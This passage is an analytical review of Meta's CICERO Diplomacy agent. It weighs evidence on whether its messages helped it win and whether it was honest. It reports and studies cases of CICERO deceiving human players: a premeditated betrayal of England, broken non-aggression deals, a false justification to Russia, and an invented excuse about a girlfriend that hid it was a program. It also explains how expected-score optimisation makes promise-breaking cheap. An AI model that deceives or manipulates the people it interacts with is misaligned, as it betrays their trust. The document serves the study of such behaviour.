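Wongkamjan and colleagues raised the same doubt in 2024. They objected to press reports that CICERO was "adept at negotiation and trickery", and to a summary by *Science*'s editor that said AI had "mastered" Diplomacy. The original evaluation had measured only whether CICERO won, so it could not show whether CICERO negotiated well.

"More Victories, Less Cooperation" argued that mastering Diplomacy requires communicating as well as its best players do, and concluded from experiments that CICERO did not. Varying the kinds of messages made little difference when CICERO played copies of itself, and in games with people it was less persuasive than the human players. The paper called CICERO's communication "transactional", whereas top human players build alliances.

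Jonathan May, one of the study's authors, was blunter in Lee's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, an article for the research institute where May works: "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." He said CICERO repeats the kinds of things Diplomacy players have said before, and that these do not reflect what it is doing. He thinks it plays well because it has seen a great deal of play and "knows what moves to make". He also said it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and hardly reacts to what others tell it.

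May's remarks go further than the study. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in fewer than 1% of CICERO's messages to people, a lower rate than among the human players. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that its messages had nothing to do with its moves. However, their method could detect only promises about specific moves, so it missed vaguer ones, such as an offer of alliance.

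Meta and Park both treat honesty as a virtue in CICERO and disagree only about whether it was honest. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead count deception among the skills that a master of Diplomacy must have, so in their view CICERO's relative honesty is one of its shortcomings. They still valued the game for research, partly because they thought it could help people learn to deal with deceptive AI.

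### Capability work under a cooperative label

Some readers objected to the project itself, regardless of how well CICERO talked. Several did so in *Meta AI announces Cicero*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. The most detailed criticism came from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay arguing that AI improves mainly through more computing power and data.

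Branwen called CICERO "gain-of-lambda-function research", a play on gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities, sometimes making it more dangerous, to study it. Branwen saw few realistic benefits, since no one needs a program that plays Diplomacy, and ranked the work "among the worser things you could be researching". Meta had described Diplomacy as a game that requires "building trust, negotiating and cooperating", and Branwen replied, "you left out some relevant verbs there". Another commenter supplied them, describing the point of the game as "manipulating and backstabbing your way to world domination".

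Branwen also suggested how a program with honest parts could deceive. Each promise may match CICERO's plan when CICERO makes it. But if some statements tend to lead to positions where betrayal is advantageous, a system that chooses by expected score may come to favor those statements, even though no part of it is designed to lie. Branwen concluded that honesty is "a system-level property", like security or reliability, but was not sure that CICERO had come to deceive in this way.

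Branwen conceded that this was "far from the most blatantly harmful research" but was more troubled by what it implied about AI researchers, who Branwen thought would not restrain themselves. The commenter who had listed backstabbing was glad that the project had apparently produced no frightening general techniques, but thought that researchers should not have tried to make a model good at this game. Because this is an objection to the goal, evidence that CICERO was clumsy or harmless would not answer it.

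Others in the thread disagreed. One pointed out that Meta had built a complicated, specialized system and said it was "not much of an update on AI capabilities". Another, who worked on AI safety, thought the components that gave fairly honest explanations of CICERO's intended moves could be useful in a system that was not designed to win. They still saw CICERO as a reason for regulation, because the technology could be used for good or bad purposes.

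In a November 2022 essay that Communications of the ACM republished, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the fullest argument that CICERO's abilities would not extend beyond Diplomacy. They called the results "genuinely impressive" but stressed how much the researchers had designed by hand. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, learns entirely from self-play, so researchers could adapt it to a larger Go board with little extra work. Adapting CICERO to a new Diplomacy map would be much harder, because people would first have to play another 125,000 or so games on it to provide training data. Marcus and Davis asked whether Meta had built an AI that could manipulate people, left the question open, and credited the company for publishing the code so that others could investigate.

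Branwen rejected Marcus and Davis's explanation of CICERO's success. Branwen thought the important ingredients were a large neural network and a great deal of computation, and that most of the special machinery would soon prove unnecessary. The dispute affects how seriously to take the objection to the project. If Marcus and Davis were right, CICERO's negotiating skill would be hard to transfer to other settings. If Branwen was right, larger general-purpose models would acquire the same skill anyway, which would make the skill more worrying and Meta's contribution less important.

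### Where the views conflict

The disagreements come down to four questions.

| Question | Meta | Park and colleagues | Wongkamjan and colleagues | Branwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did CICERO's words help it win? | Yes, people wanted to work with it | Yes, some players believed its false promises | Very little | Yes, it could "talk a lot of human players into losing" |
| Was it honest? | Largely | No | More than people were | Perhaps in each message, but not as a whole |
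| Did it solve trust and commitment? | It built enough trust to win allies | No, it did not keep its commitments | No, it lacked the alliance building of top players | No, it betrays when that pays |
| Was it cooperation research? | Yes | They discuss its risks instead | They value the game as a test of cooperation | No, it was capability work |

Some of these views are compatible. Because CICERO could change its plan after sending a message, Meta could be right that most messages were honest when sent, and Park right that CICERO broke many of the resulting agreements. They cannot both be right about the message to England, which Park and colleagues describe as false from the moment CICERO sent it. CICERO could also have broken promises less often than people and still have deceived someone badly in a few games. But it could hardly have been both an expert liar and, as May said, bad at being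 duplicitous.

How much CICERO's messages contributed to its results affects the other questions. If CICERO won almost entirely through its moves, its record is little evidence of whether honesty helps players win at Diplomacy, because it would have scored about the same with honest or dishonest messages. The case for seeing CICERO as a dangerous manipulator would also be weaker, since a manipulator needs people to act on what it tells them.

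Someone could accept almost any answer to the first three questions and still object to the project. Research aimed at cooperation can produce methods that help a system exploit people. For example, a prediction of how a person will respond to a proposal is equally useful for finding a deal that benefits both sides and for finding when an ally has left a border undefended.

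## Whether CICERO's words helped it win

CICERO has played people in three published sets of games: 40 in the online league of 2022, 24 that Wongkamjan and colleagues organized for their 2024 study, and 12 in a follow-up by the same group. It could send messages in all of them, so its wins alone do not show whether the messages helped. Researchers have had to use comparisons to find out, some involving people but most involving only programs.

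### The 2022 league

CICERO played in the league from August 19 to October 13, in games of about two hours. Its average score was 25.8%, which left 74.2% for its six opponents, or an average of 12.4% each. The description "more than double the human average" therefore follows from the 25.8%. An average player in a seven-player game gets 14.3%.

CICERO finished in the top 10% only among participants who played more than one game. The scores that Bakhtin and colleagues published list 46 of them, with CICERO fourth. Among all 83 players it came tenth, just outside the top 10%, but six of the nine players above it had played only one game. Only one person who played at least five games had a higher average score, 35% across 11 games.

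CICERO's 40 league games are a small sample for Diplomacy. Diplodocus-High, Meta's earlier no-press agent, had a standard error of four points over 50 games. If CICERO's scores varied about as much, its standard error would be four or five points. It was very probably better than the average league player, but the league results don't show whether it was better than the strongest ones. Within the league, CICERO also won an eight-game tournament that ranked entrants by their best three of up to six games. That rule favored people who played often, and Bakhtin and colleagues report that only six of the 21 entrants played at least five games.

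The researchers did not tell players that a program was in their game, because in their earlier no-press tournament, where people did know, several players said they had tried to find the program in order to attack it. CICERO therefore earned its league score while people took it for a person and treated it as one. Its opponents wrote to it slightly more than it wrote to them, sending about 160 of the average 292 messages per game that it sent or received.

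### Support orders before and after a conversation

Support orders, which allies have to match exactly, give a closer view of the effect of conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues took the positions from the league games and compared the orders CICERO gave with those it would have given at the start of the turn, before anyone had sent a message. They also calculated what Diplodocus-High, which ignores all messages, would have ordered. They called a support coordinated if it went to or from the agent and the supported move took place, and effective if the outcome would have been different without it.

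| Whose orders | Coordinated supports per game | Effective supports per game |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| CICERO before the turn's conversation | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| CICERO after it | 2.60 | 1.48 |
| The human players | 3.51 | 1.72 |

Conversation added about half a coordinated support per game, a gain of 25%, in games of up to 16 movement turns.

This comparison probably understates the effect. The researchers could recalculate CICERO's orders but not those of the human players, who had already talked to CICERO when they gave them. Suppose CICERO, playing Germany, plans from the start to move from Berlin to Silesia and then persuades Austria to support the move. Austria's support counts as coordinated with both CICERO's opening plan and its final orders, so the comparison shows no gain, even though CICERO's message won that support. The comparison mostly captures cases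 in which CICERO changes its own orders to fit what someone has told it.

The comparison with human players is more awkward for Meta. Humans coordinated about a third more often than CICERO, yet CICERO scored twice as much, so its lead did not come from better coordination. Its messages could still have helped by keeping it from falling further behind in coordination.

### Why more messages meant more points

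To find out which parts of CICERO mattered, Bakhtin and colleagues ran games between programs. In each pairing, one program faced six copies of another and played each of the seven powers 40 times, for a total of 280 games. The six opponents were either copies of CICERO or copies of a program that imitated the orders and messages of highly rated human players.

| The seventh player | Score against six imitators | Score against six CICEROs |
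|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| CICERO sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| CICERO reading messages but sending none | 13.7% | Not run |
| CICERO neither reading nor sending messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| CICERO with a value model trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| An imitator | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Messages seem to have been decisive against the imitators. CICERO's score fell by more than half when it stopped sending messages, even though it could still read the other players' messages. Diplodocus-High scored 11.3%, less than an equal share, even though it was a much stronger tactical player than its opponents.

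The content of CICERO's messages, however, made no visible difference to its score. Without intents or filters, the score stayed the same or rose slightly (a gap of 3.5 points could be due to chance here). Removing only the nonsense filters had the same result, with a score of 35.8%. Sending more messages did raise the score. Across all the versions, Bakhtin and colleagues found that the score against imitators was almost perfectly correlated with the number of messages sent. In these games the filters mainly reduced the number of messages.

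The researchers traced this to the same weakness that led England to move an army to Belgium after Russia thanked it for an agreement that didn't exist. In the archive of human games, players who exchange many friendly messages are usually allies already, so a model that imitates them acts like an ally when it receives many friendly messages. A friendly message with no content therefore influences the model as much as a good proposal does.

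CICERO's planner makes it harder to persuade in this way. Against six CICEROs, sending four times as many messages added 1.4 points, about the size of the margin of error, and dropping the intents added nothing.

Talk still had some value among copies of CICERO. Against six of them, a version that neither read nor sent messages scored 10.5%, about a quarter less than an equal share. The researchers did not test a version that could read but not write in this setting, so the loss could have come from failing to persuade, failing to listen, or both. Among players as strong as CICERO, judging positions well mattered more than conversation. Replacing the value model with one trained only on human games lowered the score by 6.1 points, and an imitator with full use of language scored only 4.5%.

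CICERO's results against imitators and copies of itself may not hold against people. The league version used the faster message schedule, so the closest version in the table is the one that scored 50.4% against imitators. Against people, the league version scored 25.8%. The imitators were evidently much easier to beat or win over than the league's players, and the researchers warned that games against imitators may be an unreliable way to judge changes to a program's dialogue. Human records don't settle whether messages help players win either. The best players on the website write far more than average, but perhaps only because they have more plans to discuss.

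### CICERO against itself in 2024

Wongkamjan and colleagues started from the same question and also had CICERO play itself, in 180 games. In each game they chose three of the seven copies at random and allowed them to communicate, while the other four played as if the game were no-press. The three talkers used one of three kinds of message, with 60 games for each kind:

- Natural language, as in the original CICERO.
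- Only messages that a parser could translate into game actions. The parser used abstract meaning representation, a notation that reduces a sentence to who does what to whom.
- Random messages from old human games, matched to the sender, the recipient and the year.

The games stopped after 14 movement turns. The researchers used a regression to estimate how many supply centers each kind of message was worth, after allowing for the power each copy played. Action-only messages did best, earning 0.2 centers more than random ones. Playing France earned 2.8 centers more than playing Russia, the median power. The researchers concluded that choosing the best power had 14 times the effect of choosing the best way to communicate.

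That ratio is less informative than it seems because the 95% interval for the effect of the action-only messages runs from a loss of 0.5 centers to a gain of 0.9. An average player holds 4.9 centers, so a gain of 0.9 would be substantial, and the experiment could not rule it out.

The 0.2 gain is over random messages, but the disputed claim is that CICERO would do as well without any messages. If simply hearing from another player had some value, as it did for the imitators, random messages would have had it too, and the comparison would leave that value out. Each talking copy also had only two others who could answer. The result fits the 2022 simulations, in which the quality of messages made no measurable difference to a CICERO that received them, but it is weak evidence about whether quality matters when people receive them.

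### Twenty wins in 24 games with people

For the games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league. Each game had two to four people, and copies of CICERO filled the other seats.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but several copies of it played in each game. They held 99 of the 168 seats, or 59%, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally strong. The chance of 20 or more wins would then have been roughly 1%, so the advantage is real, though much smaller than the 20 wins make it look. On average, each CICERO won about 20% of the time and each person about 6%, compared with 14% if all players had been equal.

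The average number of supply centers at the end of the game shows where the advantage lay.

| Power | Human players | CICERO |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

CICERO did better with every power, but the gap ranged from almost nothing for Italy to nearly seven centers for Austria. The averages come from few games, as people played France 14 times and England only five.

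The Austrian gap could reflect CICERO's diplomatic skill, since Austria is surrounded by neighbors and depends on them for its survival. But it could also come from the set-up. People and CICEROs playing Austria both had mostly CICEROs for neighbors, but only the CICEROs were dealing with copies that shared their habits. Meta's researchers had already seen with DORA how much an agent can gain from playing among copies of itself. The 2022 league avoids this problem because it had one CICERO playing with six people.

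### Persuasion

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before each turn's negotiation, and recorded the intent CICERO had computed. They counted a message as persuasive if it suggested a move that the recipient had not planned but then made. People and CICERO each suggested moves in about 8% of their messages.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with CICERO |
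|---|---|---|
| A human player | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| CICERO | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as CICERO at persuading another person to change their orders. The software that detected persuasion was reasonably accurate. When experts checked a sample, 81% of the cases it had flagged were real, and it had found 72% of the real ones.

The rate may have been lower because CICERO's suggestions were worse or less well argued, or because people discounted suggestions they thought came from a program. They knew that some of the players were programs, and they were about twice as likely to suspect a lie in a message from CICERO as in one from a person. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and there may be others. The rate might have been higher in the league, where nobody suspected that any player was a program.

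CICERO also sent about 205 messages per seat, compared with 107 for a person. At an attempt rate of 8%, its 6,960 messages to people would include about 60 successful suggestions, or 0.6 per CICERO seat. The 2,276 messages between people would include just under 40, or a little under 0.6 per human seat. CICERO had more people to write to, so this doesn't prove equal influence, but it does mean that CICERO's higher volume made up for some of its lower persuasiveness.

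A suggestion can also count as a success without being useful, and the measure misses some useful messages. It doesn't count a message that reassures a neighbor into leaving a border alone, because the neighbor's plan never changes. It also misses agreements that took a long conversation to reach, since the software looked back only one message.

The low figures in the right-hand column show that CICERO was the harder player to persuade. One would expect this from its design, and it fits May's complaint that CICERO hardly reacts to what others tell it. But the support figures from the league show that CICERO did change some of its orders after talking with other players.

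### Whether people could tell

Unlike the league's players, those in 2024 knew a program was in the game, and the researchers asked them throughout to guess which powers were human. They scored the guesses with the F-score, which combines the share of a player's accusations that are right with the share of programs the player finds, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end. Players who had met CICERO before did better than newcomers, who reached 0.77.

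Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that people can reliably identify CICERO once they know that such programs exist. This is hard to judge because about two-thirds of the opponents each person faced were programs. Someone who marked all six opponents as programs would have found every program, been wrong about a third of the accusations, and earned an F-score of about 0.8, assuming that the score measured success at finding programs. The final score of 0.81 was barely higher. The players were not very confident either. In 29% of 42 survey responses, players agreed that they could identify all the AIs, and in 33% they disagreed.

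In the same survey, 52% of respondents disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% who disagreed that they had been able to make plans with other players. Only 14% said they enjoyed talking with the AIs. These answers are hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that people often preferred to work with CICERO, although the people in Meta's games didn't know they were working with an AI.

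### CICERO's words in human hands

One experiment did vary messages and moves separately in games with people. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned CICERO into an adviser for human players. They ran 12 games with 41 players, including veterans and complete beginners. On every turn, the software randomly gave each player no advice, suggested messages, suggested moves, or both.

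The researchers then estimated how each condition affected the number of supply centers a player gained that turn. Receiving no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centers, and receiving only suggested messages was also associated with a loss. Suggested moves alone were associated with a slight gain, and moves and messages together with the largest gain.

So CICERO's messages seem to have helped people only when they came with its suggested moves. That makes sense because most useful messages in Diplomacy are about moves, and a well-worded request for support into Silesia does little for a player with no good plan for Silesia. The effects are small, though, and players rarely sent the messages as written. Beginners accepted 6.3% of them and veterans 3.4%, while beginners accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves. Some players kept the idea but changed the words, such as one who was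 offered "bounce in Galicia again?" and sent a politer version of the same question.

Gu and colleagues also noticed that when a player showed interest in an alliance with another power, the program sometimes recommended moves that the other power would see as hostile. The researchers suspected that the advice suited CICERO's own aims better than those of a person willing to give up some immediate gain for a partner. CICERO won eight of the 12 games, again with several copies playing.

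### The missing test

The direct way to settle the question would be to enter two versions of CICERO in the same league, one that talks and one that doesn't, without telling the players which is which. No published study seems to have done this. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a similar experiment, with five to ten more games against people in which CICERO could send only information about moves. Wongkamjan's 2025 publications include a paper on detecting deception in negotiations and the study of CICERO as an adviser, but not that experiment. It would have tested only whether CICERO needs conversation beyond proposing moves, since CICERO could still have asked other players for specific support.

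The nearest substitute is Diplodocus-High, which averaged 27% in 50 no-press games against people, about the same as CICERO's 25.8% in the league. The two sets of games differed in several ways. The no-press players knew that a program was present, and Bakhtin and colleagues let those games run past 1908, with a 20% chance of ending each year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40% chance each year after that. The contractor who ran the games stopped many of the first 80 too early. Still, planning like CICERO's was enough, without dialogue, to score nearly twice as much as an average player.

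Diplodocus-High also cooperated to some extent without language. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a December 2022 essay, quotes a strong player's video commentary on the agent: "it could cooperate, it could signal and it could stab."

The people in those games were also silent, which the comparison leaves out. In full-press Diplomacy, a player who says nothing faces six others who can arrange supports with one another, and league players arranged 3.5 supports per game. Against imitators that talked, Diplodocus-High's score fell from well above an equal share to slightly below it. Imitators exaggerate the penalty for silence because they treat a lack of friendly messages as a sign of hostility, but people may well do the same to some extent. A silent CICERO in the 2022 league could plausibly have scored anywhere from about an equal share to almost as much as the talking one did.

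The evidence is firmer on whether the quality of CICERO's messages mattered. In every test that varied what CICERO said while it kept talking, better messages brought no measurable gain. People were also more persuasive than CICERO and coordinated more often. CICERO probably had to talk for other players to treat it as a possible ally at all, but nothing published so far indicates that it won by talking well.

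## Whether CICERO was honest

The 82 people who played against CICERO in the league read its messages and planned around them, whether or not the messages helped it win. Meta described the messages as largely honest, while Park and colleagues called CICERO an expert liar. Part of the dispute comes from using "honest" to mean several different things.

A Diplomacy player can be honest in one respect and dishonest in others. Suppose Austria tells Germany that its army in Bohemia will support the move from Berlin to Silesia. Austria is sincere if it plans to give that order at the time it writes the message. It keeps its word if it still gives the order when the turn ends, perhaps a dozen messages later. If it drops the plan and doesn't tell Germany, it withholds something Germany needs to know. If it also says that Russia has agreed to stay out of Silesia, when Russia has agreed to nothing,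 it invents a fact.

### Meaning it at the time

Meta's case for CICERO's honesty rests on the agent's sincerity. Mike Lewis, a member of the team, put this most clearly in a 2022 Twitter post, cited in *AI Deception*, saying that all of CICERO's messages "correspond to actions it currently plans to take", though it sometimes changes its mind. Bakhtin and colleagues published no count of the promises CICERO made, kept or broke, so the evidence for its sincerity is the agent's design and their tests of parts of the system.

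The most useful of these is Bakhtin and colleagues' test of the filter for messages that contradicted CICERO's plan. They ran it on messages from five games that an early version of CICERO had played against people. The filter let through seven contradictions among about 760 messages, or just under 1%. At that rate, CICERO would have contradicted its own plan about once per league game. The numbers are small, but they support a narrow version of Meta's claim, that when CICERO wrote about its own moves for the current turn, it nearly always described the moves it was planning at the time.

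The experts' ratings gave a lower figure, 93%, but the ratings covered unfiltered messages. The experts had also deliberately chosen interesting positions, which were probably harder than usual as a result.

The claim is narrow because an intent contained only the orders of CICERO and the person it was writing to. It could not include a third player's moves, a condition such as "if Germany attacks", or a general attitude toward an ally. The researchers considered intents that covered third parties or set a message's tone, but decided against them because they would be harder to label in human games and harder for the planner to choose. A message such as "you can count on me" therefore could not contradict the plan.

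The training data may also have taught CICERO to sound friendly when it planned an attack. Suppose a human player promised peace while preparing to attack, and the model that labelled old messages with plans correctly predicted the attack. The dialogue model would then be trained on a friendly message paired with a hostile plan. Removing suspected lies from the labelling model's data should have made such pairs rarer, because it trained that model to predict plans that matched the messages. This is an inference from the method, and the researchers do not report how often it happened.

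### What a promise weighed

Keeping a promise is a matter of the orders CICERO gave at the end of the turn, which it chose by expected score plus 0.003 × ln τ, τ being the anchor policy's probability for the move. Call the best move that keeps a promise K and the best move that breaks it B, and write Q for expected score. CICERO breaks the promise when

Q(B) + 0.003 × ln τ(B) > Q(K) + 0.003 × ln τ(K)

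which is the same as

Q(B) − Q(K) > 0.003 × ln(τ(K) / τ(B))

If the conversation makes keeping the deal four times as likely as breaking it, the right-hand side is 0.003 × ln 4, or about 0.004. A gain of 0.4% of the game's points, or about 3% of an average player's score, is then enough for CICERO to break its word.

| How much likelier the anchor makes keeping the promise | Gain above which CICERO breaks it |
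|---|---|
| Equally likely | Any gain |
| 4 times | 0.4% of the game's points |
| 20 times | 0.9% |
| 100 times | 1.4% |
| 1,000 times | 2.1% |

These are small amounts in Diplomacy. In the earlier example, France could gain almost six percentage points by seizing an English center instead of giving the support it had promised. If CICERO's estimates agreed with those scores, France would keep its promise only if the anchor rated doing so about 200 million times as likely as breaking it. At much smaller ratios, CICERO's shortlist of moves would already have mattered more, because it might have left out a betrayal that people almost never commit.

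The weight CICERO gave a promise was also small compared with the errors its designers expected in its estimates. When it compared candidate messages, it generally ignored differences in expected score below 0.007, because the researchers did not want it to react to differences that might mean nothing. At odds of four to one, a promise counted for less than that, so a slight change in the estimates after another player's message could be enough to make CICERO go back on it.

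The gain CICERO needed to break a promise may have varied during the game. If the researchers applied their first-turn and uncertainty adjustments to the 0.003 as well, CICERO would have needed a gain of about 4% of the points to break a four-to-one promise in a typical opening. Later on, it would have needed about 0.8% in a position twice as uncertain as the opening, and less than 0.1% where the next turn could hardly change anyone's prospects.

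The formula has no term for promises. The anchor measures what people usually do after a similar conversation, and people sometimes break their promises. In a position where most human players would betray their ally, the anchor favors betrayal, so CICERO keeps its word only if it expects some gain from doing so.

### Four exchanges from the games

The game records that Meta released contain cases in which this hurt CICERO's allies. Park and colleagues picked out several, but they were looking for deception and did not count how often CICERO kept its promises, so their examples show what it could do but not how often it did it. The records may also be incomplete, because Meta asked players for permission to publish their conversations. In game 438141, the only one that Park and colleagues list by number, CICERO played France, and the record includes only its conversations with England, Germany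 and Russia.

In the most serious case, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, which lies off England's east coast. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack and that England thought it had French support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated, arguing that CICERO cannot simply have changed its mind because it planned the attack before it made the promise.

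The order of the messages does not quite prove this. Because CICERO replanned after every message, it could have planned to attack, switched to defending England when England wrote, and then switched back. Two such switches are possible, since they would have lost CICERO less than half a percent of the points. But this is only an inference about the game, and it is strained because both switches would have to come at exactly the moments that suited the attack.

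Another possible explanation is that separate machines ran CICERO's six conversations. A new message from Germany did not interrupt the machine that was writing to England, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that messages could therefore be slightly out of date. This might explain one wrong sentence to England, but it does not easily explain a whole exchange that left England convinced. The language model also took all six conversations as input, including everything CICERO had already told Germany.

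The limits of the intent seem to explain the case best. The plan behind a message to England listed French and English orders but no German ones. If Germany's fleet was to make the attack, the French orders might have contained nothing hostile to England, and the filter would have passed a promise of help "if anyone invades" as consistent with the plan. This too is inference, and checking it would require the plan CICERO held when it wrote to England. Under any of these explanations, England believed something false because of what CICERO had told it, and CICERO reported that belief to England's attacker as useful news. Under Park and colleagues' definition, a regular pattern of such cases would be deception, whatever the planner had been calculating.

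In another exchange, CICERO, again as France, agreed with England to keep an area free of both countries' units, then soon afterward proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. CICERO's design explains much of this. Players usually mean such a zone to last several turns, but CICERO's planner worked only on the current turn, and even the moves it produced by imitating people went no further than the next movement turn. It could therefore agree to a lasting arrangement without calculating whether it would later choose to keep it.

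The designers had encouraged such offers. In one of the expert messages they used to set the style of CICERO's openings, Austria tells Germany it is "happy to keep Tyr/Boh as DMZs if you are", meaning that Tyrolia and Bohemia would stay empty. It is unknown whether this example influenced the promise to England, but it shows the kind of friendliness the designers wanted in an opening message.

In one game, CICERO played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia. CICERO attacked anyway. When Russia asked why, CICERO answered that, "to be honest", it had expected Russia to take its guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. Haydn Belfield posted the exchange on Twitter in 2022 and remarked that CICERO seemed to have deceived Russia and to be justifying the deception.

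A modest gain would have been enough to prompt the attack, but the excuse is harder to explain. CICERO's planner predicted treachery from other players, since it gave some simulated players a λ as low as 0.001. Even if the odds otherwise favored keeping a promise four to one, such a player would be as likely as not to break it for 0.14% of the points. So CICERO may have predicted a Russian attack. But the planner passed only orders to the language model, never reasons, and the model was bad at explanations. Its answer was most likely the kind that human players write when asked this question, and would have been true only by luck.

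CICERO's machines once failed for ten minutes during a game. When it came back, another player asked where it had been, and CICERO said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of the lead researchers, posted the exchange on Twitter with a "lol". Park and colleagues call the reply a bald-faced lie that may have increased the other player's trust.

CICERO's excuse about a girlfriend was false, and no change of plan could explain it. The intents covered only moves on the board, so nothing tied its other statements to the truth. Bakhtin and colleagues knew that the model invented details about its personal life because human players chat about theirs. Their rule against off-topic claims blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "internet", but evidently none relating to girlfriends. In a sample of 1,330 raw messages, it removed ten. Nobody had designed CICERO to invent an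 excuse, and its planner had not worked out that this one would help. But the excuse did help to conceal that CICERO was a program, which the researchers were deliberately hiding.

### Changing the plan and saying nothing

CICERO was poorly equipped to tell people when it could no longer keep a promise. The model that decided when CICERO should message someone took the conversation and the board as input, but not CICERO's plan. The rule that prompted messages about support and joint attacks made up for this when CICERO planned to cooperate, but Bakhtin and colleagues describe no rule that prompted a message when CICERO abandoned such a plan.

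Even if CICERO did write again, the filter that removed messages likely to lower its expected score discouraged a frank correction. An ally who learns that support is no longer coming can defend itself or look for help elsewhere, so a correction would often lower CICERO's expected score. An apology after the attack would hurt its score less, because the orders have already taken effect. This is an inference from CICERO's design, and nobody has counted how often the filter stopped it from warning an ally.

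Most players would think it reasonable for CICERO to hide its attacks from its enemies. Its silence is harder to judge when it has made the other player a specific promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues count it as deception when a player drops a promised move without saying so, even if the promise was sincere when made. In their example, Germany agrees to move to Sweden, then decides to defend itself against France instead and doesn't tell England, which may waste a support order on the move. By that standard, CICERO deceived someone whenever its plan changed after an explicit promise and it didn't mention the change.

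### How often CICERO broke its word

Wongkamjan and colleagues published the only count of CICERO's broken promises, based on their 24 games between CICERO and people. Their software recorded a broken commitment whenever a player's orders contradicted a move the player had promised in a message.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
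| CICERO to another CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| A person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.22% |
| A person to another person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.54% |

By this count, people broke their word roughly twice as often as CICERO did. But the software made many mistakes. Only about half of the cases it flagged in a checked sample were real (a precision of 0.51), and it found 71% of the real ones (a recall of 0.71). Correcting for both errors would lower CICERO's rate toward people to about 0.55% and people's rate toward each other to about 1.1%. The ratio stays the same only if the software was equally accurate for both kinds of player, and it may not have been, because people tend to write about moves less explicitly than CICERO does.

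CICERO broke about as many promises as people did when counted by player instead of by message. Across all recipients, the software detected 130 broken commitments from the 99 CICERO seats, or 1.3 per seat in each game, and 98 from the 69 human seats, or 1.4 per seat. CICERO's rate per message was lower because it wrote about twice as much as a person.

The software looked only for promises about specific moves, so it was likely to miss most of Park and colleagues' examples. It would often miss an agreement to keep a zone empty or not to attack one another, and would always miss a lie about something outside the game, such as CICERO's invented girlfriend. The low rate is therefore compatible with the damaging transcripts. CICERO may usually have kept its promises about the current turn but been unreliable about longer-term or vaguer commitments.

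People's own reports of lying are harder to use, because CICERO could not supply any. Wongkamjan and colleagues took the method from *It Takes Two to Lie*, a 2020 study in which Denis Peskov and colleagues had Diplomacy players label every message they sent or received as truthful or not. In the 2024 games, people marked 273 of their messages to CICERO and 45 of their messages to each other as lies. The researchers divided both numbers by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. But people lied in 5.3% of their messages to CICERO and 2.0% of their messages to each other, so they lied to CICERO at between two and three times the rate. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people did not expect it to hold a grudge.

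People also judged 14.4% of CICERO's messages (1,005 of 6,960) to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But players were very poor at detecting lies. In messages between people, where the truth is known from the sender, they made 162 accusations, of which five were correct, and missed 40 of the 45 lies. The 14.4% probably reflects how CICERO came across more than how often it lied. Its messages sometimes contradicted one another, and players watching for a program may have taken the contradictions for deceit. The study did not test this explanation.

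No study has yet directly measured CICERO's sincerity in games with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded CICERO's plans as it played, but used them to measure persuasion. A test of sincerity would need the same information, and would compare each message with CICERO's plan at the time and then with its final orders. This would separate promises CICERO never meant to keep from those it later abandoned.

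### Playing as a person

CICERO's opponents in 2022 thought everyone in the game was human, and CICERO did not have to send any message to create this false belief. Meta was responsible for this deception. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game allowed play against programs, but it did not tell the people in CICERO's league games that one of their six opponents was a program.

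Bakhtin and colleagues worried that players would hunt for the program, and they also wanted to see whether CICERO could pass for a person. In the 2024 results, people who knew that CICERO was playing lied to it much more than to each other, which supports the worry that players would treat a program differently. If the league players had known about CICERO, its score would have reflected their attitude to programs as well as its skill.

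The researchers tried to keep players from learning that CICERO was an AI. In explaining how they timed its messages, they list the risk that an unnatural rhythm might reveal that it was not human. At the end of the research, at least 55 days after the first league game, they told everyone who had taken part the truth. By then, two people had each played 11 games with CICERO, perhaps 20 hours of play. The researchers also asked for consent before publishing anyone's conversations and offered players a way to contact them directly.

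Telling people afterward is a common compromise in research that depends on deception, and the players lost little more than ranking points from a few evenings of play. Vice, in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, described the website's community as extremely receptive to the researchers. But players who later agreed to have their conversations published had not agreed to talk with a program in the first place. Meta could have asked league members beforehand whether they would accept a program in some of their games without being told which ones. That would have made some players suspicious, as in the no-press games, but they would have agreed to the uncertainty.

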